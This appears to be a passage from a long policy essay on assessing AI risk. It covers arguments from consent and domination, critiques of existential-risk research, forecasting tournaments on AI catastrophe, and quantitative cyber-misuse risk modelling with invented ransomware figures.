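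The period a risk assessment covers matters just as much. Häggström imagines an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the calculation for the same model also includes an estimated 10 million billion people who could live on Earth in the future, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Häggström thinks arguments about AI don't need the larger figure, because a danger to everyone now alive is reason enough to worry.

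A total can also hide who bears the harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, describe complaints by janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices in March 2020 that their contractors had them clean rooms without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used them. Amazon's technology and finance staff, meanwhile, received full information and protection. Suppose that such a policy cut infections among 500 office staff from 50 to 5, while 10 of the 20 janitors were still infected. Total infections would fall from 60 to 15, but half the janitors would be infected, compared with 1% of the office staff.

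*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that developers base common thresholds for misuse on expected harm. This would make their policies easier to compare, but under this measure ten expected deaths count the same whether they are spread across a country or concentrated in one town. Analysts can report the harm to each group separately, but how much a regulator should care about the difference is a question of fairness.

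### The argument from consent

Häggström asks the reader to imagine a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström was writing, and finds the driver more considerate in one respect, because the driver asks the passenger before taking the risk.

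Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would forbid far too much. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a project, about 8,000 would refuse, and one refusal would be enough to stop it. Häggström accepts this objection, which he takes partly from Hansson, and concludes that requiring individual consent would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly doubts that people who object in principle to raising others' risk of death can apply that principle to AI without hypocrisy, since they probably drive, for example, which also puts others at risk.

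A veto imposes risks too. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment, the patients who die without that treatment never agreed to the veto. The taxi example avoids this problem because the passengers lose only five minutes by waiting.

Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He adds that neither condition is met today. Requiring collective consent would not forbid too much, since a majority could approve a risky project. But this is consent only in a loose sense. An election can offer a fair procedure, but people who voted against the project would still face the danger, as would people in countries that held no vote.

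Voters could not decide on every model separately, so they would have to set a general limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, suggests that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. He fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting.

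Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk at 2% would mean limiting the risk from each release to about 1 in 1,700. Voters would need to know whether they were setting a limit for one product or for the whole industry.

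### The argument from domination

Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never find out. Most people would say that the friend has wronged you, but it is hard to say what harm you have suffered. Maheshwari (2021) argues that a risk which never materialises is harmful only through its effects, such as distress, and this case has no such effects. Philosophers have therefore looked for a wrong that does not depend on harm. Some say it is the victim's lack of control, and others say it is the loss of safe options.

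Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the wrong in imposing risk lies in domination, an idea from republican political philosophy, especially the work of Philip Pettit. One person dominates another if they have the power to interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere.

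Maheshwari and Nyholm's main case is the testing of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were looser. One car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Residents had no formal say in the tests, could not easily avoid the cars and had little power over the companies. Maheshwari and Nyholm conclude that the companies wronged the residents, including those the cars never hit.

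This argument forbids less than a requirement of individual consent would. Ordinary drivers put one another at risk, but the risk is mutual and the law punishes reckless driving. A swimming coach exposes pupils to some danger, but they can find another coach. An AI developer dominates people to the extent that it can expose them to danger, they cannot avoid the danger, and neither courts nor regulators can hold the developer to account. A licence open to court challenge by the people affected, or strict liability for damage, would reduce the domination even if some of those people never agreed to the release.

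Maheshwari and Nyholm go too far, however, when they say that a dominating imposition of risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. They also say that domination comes in degrees, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes the view that any degree of it reduces freedom. A slight loss of freedom could be worth a large reduction in deaths, for example if officials had to release a vaccine before anyone could contest the decision. The republican theory is also disputed. Pettit is responding to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to the theory but challenges the role it gives to non-domination.

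The argument is not specifically against experts, since a company owner with no technical knowledge may dominate many people, and an engineer may dominate nobody if an elected body can review and reverse the engineer's decisions.

### Cremer and Kemp on existential risk studies

Many of these complaints come together in a critique of one small field, the study of human extinction and global catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote it while working at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that belong to the field. They argue that its most influential work rests on three moral beliefs:

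- transhumanism, which values the transformation of humans into longer-lived and more capable beings
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being
- strong longtermism, which in some situations gives priority to the effects of a choice on the very distant future

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks more neutrally of the loss of humanity's "potential", and proposes that people reach safety first and then reflect on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential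 without already having some view of what it is.

Cremer and Kemp believe that few people share all three beliefs, but their evidence is indirect. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men. They acknowledge that researchers know little about what the wider population thinks, and they accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction. Their moral criticism is therefore strong against treating slow technological progress as a disaster, but much weaker against warnings that AI could kill everyone.

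Cremer and Kemp criticize the field's methods on grounds that do not depend on a survey. They object that its definitions leave open how much potential humanity would have to lose, and how permanently, for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp also think that the field focuses too much on single hazards that could kill everyone. Besides the hazard itself, climate scientists consider how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. A moderate volcanic eruption could cause a catastrophe if it disabled infrastructure the world depends on. Similarly, an AI model with modest hacking skills could do great damage if most hospitals ran old software.

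Cremer and Kemp propose to deal with the moral assumptions by studying the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour and has the same limits. They concede that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, but think that precise definitions and openly stated assumptions would improve it.

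Cremer and Kemp also warn that attempts to prevent a catastrophe can themselves do harm. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it became a basis for mass surveillance. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction could justify still more drastic measures. They cite an article in which Bostrom considers making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop anyone about to use a devastating technology. They point out that the idea, which some readers take as a thought experiment, appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. Their examples show that governments misuse emergencies, but none shows research on existential risk leading a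 government to do so.

They conclude that proposals to reduce existential risk should go through deliberative assemblies and then need the approval of a wider group of citizens. They expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes and citizens to reject extreme measures whose burdens they would bear. They also note that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war.

### Does democracy reduce existential risk?

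Some of the first replies came from members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and funds much of this research. In the forum post *Technocracy vs populism*, freedomandutility (2021) agreed that relying on experts is riskier when moral questions are unsettled, but held that public opinion is less likely to be correct. A commenter, Taymon, gave two examples. Nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would pay $100 a year in tax for it. William Wilberforce, who campaigned to end slavery in the British Empire, seemed to Taymon closer to a technocrat than a populist.

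The poll is a good reason not to base policy on polls, but Cremer and Kemp want people to deliberate, which would include confronting the cost. The example of slavery arguably supports them, because the enslaved people who bore the harm had no vote. If the decision procedure had included them, abolition would hardly have depended on Wilberforce's persuasion.

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons develop a more systematic argument from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society or which generation they belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also care greatly about existential risk, since they might belong to a generation endangered by earlier carelessness. They would also know that voters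 are often ignorant and irrational, and that politicians seeking re-election neglect the distant future. They would therefore have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to let societies experiment with alternatives that protect all the other basic liberties.

Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to a bet on a horse race. A gambler with no time to study the field sees a colt limp past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt the colt will win. Porter and Gibbons stress that they don't know which system would minimise existential risk, and that their argument might not outweigh other reasons for democracy.

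Porter and Gibbons also respond to the claim that crowds are wise. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to people who vote independently on a question with a right answer. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, it will be right only about 2% of the time. They doubt that most voters would do better than a coin toss on existential risk. They make a similar point about the research on diverse groups that Cremer and Kemp cite, because diversity helps only if the members are minimally competent.

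This is a serious objection to Cremer and Kemp's prediction that democracies will make fewer mistakes, but it does less to support rule by experts. Porter and Gibbons accept that existing democracies outperform existing non-democracies in several ways, though they doubt that democratic institutions are the reason. Their proposed experiments would be hard to judge because, as they acknowledge, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best. A ruling group might also refuse to give up power after an experiment failed.

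The two sides are closer on remedies than their titles suggest. Porter and Gibbons define democracy by equal and universal suffrage, so they count government by citizens chosen by lot as a non-democratic system worth trying. Cremer and Kemp would probably call it democratic. The argument that elections are short-sighted therefore does not count against citizens' assemblies, nor does it support a company board that answers mainly to investors.

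### Public ends and expert means

The formula for inductive risk shows how the traditional division of labour, in which the public sets the ends and experts choose the means, could work. Citizens or their representatives would decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and evaluators would estimate the probability of danger. If citizens judged a miss to be 99 times worse, the threshold for that probability would be 1%, and the evaluators would have no say in it. Citizens would need to understand what each mistake would do to people, but not how a model works.

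In practice, people often can't settle on an end until they know the means. In Taymon's poll, for example, many Americans supported a goal until they heard its price. Similarly, a public that asked for less criminal use of AI might change its mind if it learned that this required companies to read everyone's conversations. The experts would then have to return with other options, and the two groups would settle ends and means through a series of exchanges rather than separately.

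Value judgements within the estimate remain a problem, but they do not always affect the decision. The evaluators can recalculate the probability of danger using each reasonable way of counting borderline cases. If every result falls on the same side of the public's threshold, the public can leave the counting to them. Otherwise, the counting rule determines whether the model goes ahead, and the evaluators should not choose it alone.

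## Tests of expert forecasts about AI

Some expert forecasts about AI have come due, so researchers can compare them with what happened. They cannot yet do that for forecasts of extinction by 2100. For such questions, they look at whether experts agree, whether argument changes experts' minds, and whether different wording changes their answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics.

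Rose Hadshar's account, written with the Institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams while writing out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. Nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions that ran past 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and the closest predictions earned the highest scores.

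The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. The median estimates of AI risk came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe: superforecasters** | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **Catastrophe: AI experts** | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
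| **Extinction: superforecasters** | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| **Extinction: AI experts** | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants who scored well on reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates. AI experts in the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. But that fifth consisted of five people, and skill at predicting colleagues' opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting the future. Superforecasters scored higher mainly by predicting one another's forecasts, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

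Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the right answer would not be known soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

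Some participants blamed the format. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, one superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the small fraction of participants he dealt with. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. A reader there reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median comes from an unusually persistent group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

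Most of the dispute between the two groups was about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, they estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can replace human labour cheaply, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters' under this assumption, compared with about nine times without it.

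The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller debate between people concerned about AI and sceptics. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither side changed its views much. The organisers looked for short-term events that would narrow the disagreement, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about one percentage point of a 20-point gap. The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being.

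### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups' clearest error was expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

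| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are some evidence against the suspicion that AI experts habitually exaggerate what AI will do. But the four outcomes are not independent tests, because they all resulted from the rapid improvement of language models. They also concern AI's abilities rather than its dangers. A forecaster could underestimate how soon AI would win a mathematics medal and still overestimate the chance that it would kill anyone.

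On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

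Neither group's typical member beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and these rules are hard to beat on such questions. The result still weakens the case for paying for expert judgement on them. The rules offer little help with forecasting extinction from AI, because there is no past trend to extend and assuming no change means assuming that extinction will not happen.

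### The continuing panel

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

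Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, on the condition that this agreement comes before 2100. With an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, the experts' median implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only some years later, probably in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

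Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too low. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to reach 14% in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cautions that the problems change and that scores on later sets may be lower. This complicates comparisons of models over time, but the forecast still looks too low because the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

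Participants in the 2026 survey also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a figure of 3.1 hours.

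Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined another survey, whose respondents tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Policymakers who raised every expert forecast a little would therefore sometimes overshoot.

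A minister who sees only the medians also can't tell how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Among panel members who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, expectations of AI's importance by 2040 rose slightly. On a ten-point scale, they rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and only 0.07 for the public.

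### What the wording does

A small change in a question's wording can alter an estimate more than months of debate can. In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that surveys people who publish in leading AI venues, gave different respondents different versions of a question about human extinction. About 15% of the people it approached responded, 2,778 in all. The median estimate was 5% when the question asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

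Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents probably gave it the higher figure because the more specific story is easier to imagine. In the same survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave full automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is also puzzling, and it matters to anyone using the forecasts to plan.

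The low response rate could also bias the median, even in a large sample. The median will be too high if researchers who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and too low if they are too busy working on the danger to respond.

An even larger effect appeared when the Institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. According to a reader's comment under the Institute's announcement, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. A change of that size would turn 1% into 1 in 100 million. Another commenter thought the examples of very unlikely events shown with the odds might be responsible. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could account for the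 whole eightfold difference between 3% and 0.38%.

Forecasts of what other people will believe can also be misread. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to later describe AI progress as rapid is not giving rapid progress a 30% chance. She may be certain that progress will be slow and that 30% of the panel will misjudge it. According to readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error of this kind. The correction was possible because the Institute had published its exact question.

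### A panel that ranks risks

Forecasting tournaments usually need questions with a checkable answer, so they leave out much of what a regulator has to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, instead used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of answers and others' reasons, and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, in the areas they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They also rated who was vulnerable and who was responsible for acting.

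The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as before. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" countermeasures, but they had to imagine what those would be.

These numbers differ greatly from the 2022 tournament's, where the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%. A newspaper could quote either study as the experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe, but much of the difference comes from how each defined "catastrophic". The Delphi study included anything that caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. In the tournament, the word meant around 800 million deaths.

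The experts agreed most on extreme ratings. They judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible. The study counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it. For vulnerability, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones did.

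The experts disagreed about how much probability to give the worst outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. More data could help with that disagreement. They also disagreed about who should take responsibility when several companies contribute to a harm. That question is largely about what people owe one another, so another round of ratings would not show which expert was right.

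The panel was narrow in some respects. It was 68% male, and 79% of those who reported a region came from Europe or North America. Some members had nominated themselves, which may have attracted people who were already worried. Every participant needed relevant professional experience or research contributions, so the members of the public whom the panel judged most vulnerable did not rate the risks. Unlike the tournament, the study has no scored forecasts, so agreement among the panelists is not yet evidence of accuracy.

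### What a good record is worth

Correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Both the worried and the unworried groups included good short-term forecasters, so comparing their accuracy did not help resolve the disagreement about long-run risks.

Waiting until 2100 will not help much either. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving until then, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1, which is hardly enough to change anyone's mind. Some questions that resolve sooner could be more informative. The experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, though on the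 arrival of AGI rather than its danger.

When experts persistently disagree, a government cannot settle the matter by asking "the experts", because the answer depends on which experts it asks. The disagreement does not show that nobody knows anything, since one group may be nearly right. Its failure to persuade the other may be due more to the format, or to stubbornness, than to the evidence.

This difference matters for some decisions but not others. Scott Aaronson's personal limit, a 2% chance of extinction, falls between the two medians, so whether AI exceeds it depends on which group's median is used. William Saunders thinks even 1 in 1,000 is probably too high, and both medians exceed that. Participants also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share,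 even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than one caused by AI.

Formal forecasting is easiest to defend when compared with informal opinion. The median of the tournament's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, about the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Taking the median helps because individual errors partly cancel out. An official who consults one trusted adviser doesn't get that benefit. Scoring forecasts also exposes mistakes. We know that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics because they wrote down numbers before it happened. A pundit who had said that AI "might soon" do well could have claimed to be right either way.

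Researchers have compared the public with experts on some of the same questions. In the 2022 study, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. In the 2026 panel, the public's median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. That question has not yet been resolved. The 2022 result is a good reason not to replace expert estimates with a poll. It is a weaker reason to exclude citizens who have had time to study the evidence, because the public sample answered a survey while the tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments. Neither study scored the forecasts of a citizens' assembly.

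## How AI risk is assessed in practice: models, thresholds, laws and incidents

Forecasters usually give one number for a whole catastrophe. Splitting the catastrophe into a chain of steps, as engineers do for reactor accidents, lets other experts check each step separately. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a version of this method for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

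### A risk model, step by step

The analysts began by choosing attack scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists of the three gave 560 combinations. The analysts kept nine, mostly attacks of a kind that had happened before, and dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target.

Each scenario then becomes a product of four factors:

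annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success takes the most work to estimate, because an attack has many stages. The analysts break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. If an attacker has to complete every step, the analysts multiply the steps' probabilities. If two routes lead to the same goal, they calculate the chance that at least one works. For example, an attacker with a 20% chance of getting into a network by tricking an employee and a 10% chance of getting in through a software flaw has a 28% chance of getting in by at least one route (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

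Some invented figures show how the factors combine. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. Each attempt has a 28% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, and then a 50% chance of locking the files. The chance of success is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7%, so the 1,000 attempts produce 70 successes and $35 million in damage.

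The baseline describes attackers who make little or no use of AI. The analysts take its figures from incident reports, statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one reviewer.

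Next, the analysts gather evidence about AI from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test models on hacking tasks of varying difficulty. Specialists consider about five of these tasks. For each one, they imagine that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. These estimates form a curve relating test results to probabilities, which the analysts can use to estimate the effect of a new model from its score, without calling the specialists back.

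Nine cybersecurity specialists made these estimates for one scenario, first alone and then again after discussion. For each figure, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also had a language model play cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model gave probabilities similar to the specialists', but it often gave lower estimates of AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and it reported higher confidence in its answers. Nobody can yet tell which estimates are right, but a company that used only the model's would have reported a lower risk.

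In the invented example, AI might raise the number of groups from 50 to 60, the attempts per group from 20 to 30, and the chance of getting in from 28% to 48%. The damage would then rise to $108 million, about three times the baseline, although no single factor doubles.

The last step turns the experts' ranges into a range for the damage. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes. If the analysts are 90% sure that each of the three figures AI changes is right to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range runs from about $33 million to $360 million. A developer could use such a range to say it is 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed a certain amount.

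Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised the risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They found no consistent pattern in whether skilled or unskilled attackers gained more. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. The nine specialists differed much more about how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities, so evidence on the first three would probably narrow the range most. Security firms should also be able to check some of the results. For example, Murray and colleagues predict in one scenario that each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI models can solve all of BountyBench.

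Choosing to measure harm in dollars is also a value judgement, because a dollar measure includes the financial cost of a clinic's closure but probably leaves out the fear of patients whose treatment the closure delays.

### What the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models of this kind. Some of the people who built the SaferAI models helped write it, so part of the report is self-criticism.

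Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so analysts who underestimate it at one step are likely to underestimate it at others. In the ransomware example, if the three errors always went in the same direction, the range would widen to between about $14 million and $860 million. Drawing every value from one expert at a time captures some of this dependence, because a pessimist may be pessimistic throughout, but it does not capture mistakes that all the experts share. Estimating the dependence between each pair of factors soon becomes impractical, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

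Nine scenarios also cover only a small part of what attackers could do. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. If a regulator set the limit at $500 million a year, a total of $600 million across the nine scenarios would be good reason to refuse a release, but a total of $100 million would not show that the release was safe, because the missing scenarios could add another $400 million or more. Murray and colleagues accept that they have no total to compare with a risk tolerance, and that their method probably underestimates risks where much of the harm comes from rare, enormous losses.

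The models describe one typical attack against one typical defence, but defenders repair their software and attackers change tactics over time, sometimes during a single attack. The baseline will also become harder to estimate as criminals use AI for routine work, because few attacks without AI will remain to study.

There is no record of AI catastrophes to check risk models against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the models. For example, researchers could run trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without AI, and compare the results with the model's estimate for that step. They could also build several different models, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That may be all a company needs to know to decide how to spend its security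 budget, but a regulator setting a limit needs an estimate of the total damage.

Simulating experts would make it practical to assess more scenarios, but it is partly circular because a language model helps estimate how dangerous language models are. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may trust such estimates less than human ones, even if they are equally accurate.

Some workshop participants also wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. Jackson and colleagues warn that an organisation should not work for a developer and later audit it. They also expect wide participation to make the process more legitimate but agreement harder to reach. The people exposed to the risks are nearly absent from these plans. The research priorities include disclosure rules, legal protection for companies that report dangers, and an assessment body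 insulated from political pressure, but not whether the public should help choose which harms the models cover.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

A full risk model takes so much work that developers prefer capability thresholds, which they can check with cheap, automated benchmarks. Trials with human participants measure more directly how much an AI system helps attackers, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date.

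A threshold also lets a company avoid saying how much harm it would accept. One example of a full risk tolerance, from SaferAI's researchers, is less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. Few executives would want to defend such a statement to a victim, and a detailed commitment can expose a company to legal liability.

The company can no longer infer the harm from the test result. In the ransomware example, a drop in price might lead 500 criminal groups to use the AI model instead of 60. The damage would rise more than eightfold, but the model would not cross any threshold because its benchmark score would stay the same. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes in the outside world.

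Thresholds have two other weaknesses. A company that has not measured the risk cannot say how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough. A model may also be dangerous because it combines two abilities that are each below their thresholds, such as being fairly good at finding software flaws and at writing deceptive emails.

Marginal risk is often a sensible measure. If an AI model tells criminals only what they could find with a search engine, withholding it protects hardly anyone. But the measure causes problems when a company uses its competitors' models as the baseline. If five companies have similar models, any one of which would be enough for a criminal, and four have released theirs without safeguards, the fifth adds almost no danger by doing the same. Each company can correctly make this argument about itself, even though safeguards at all five would prevent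 many attacks.

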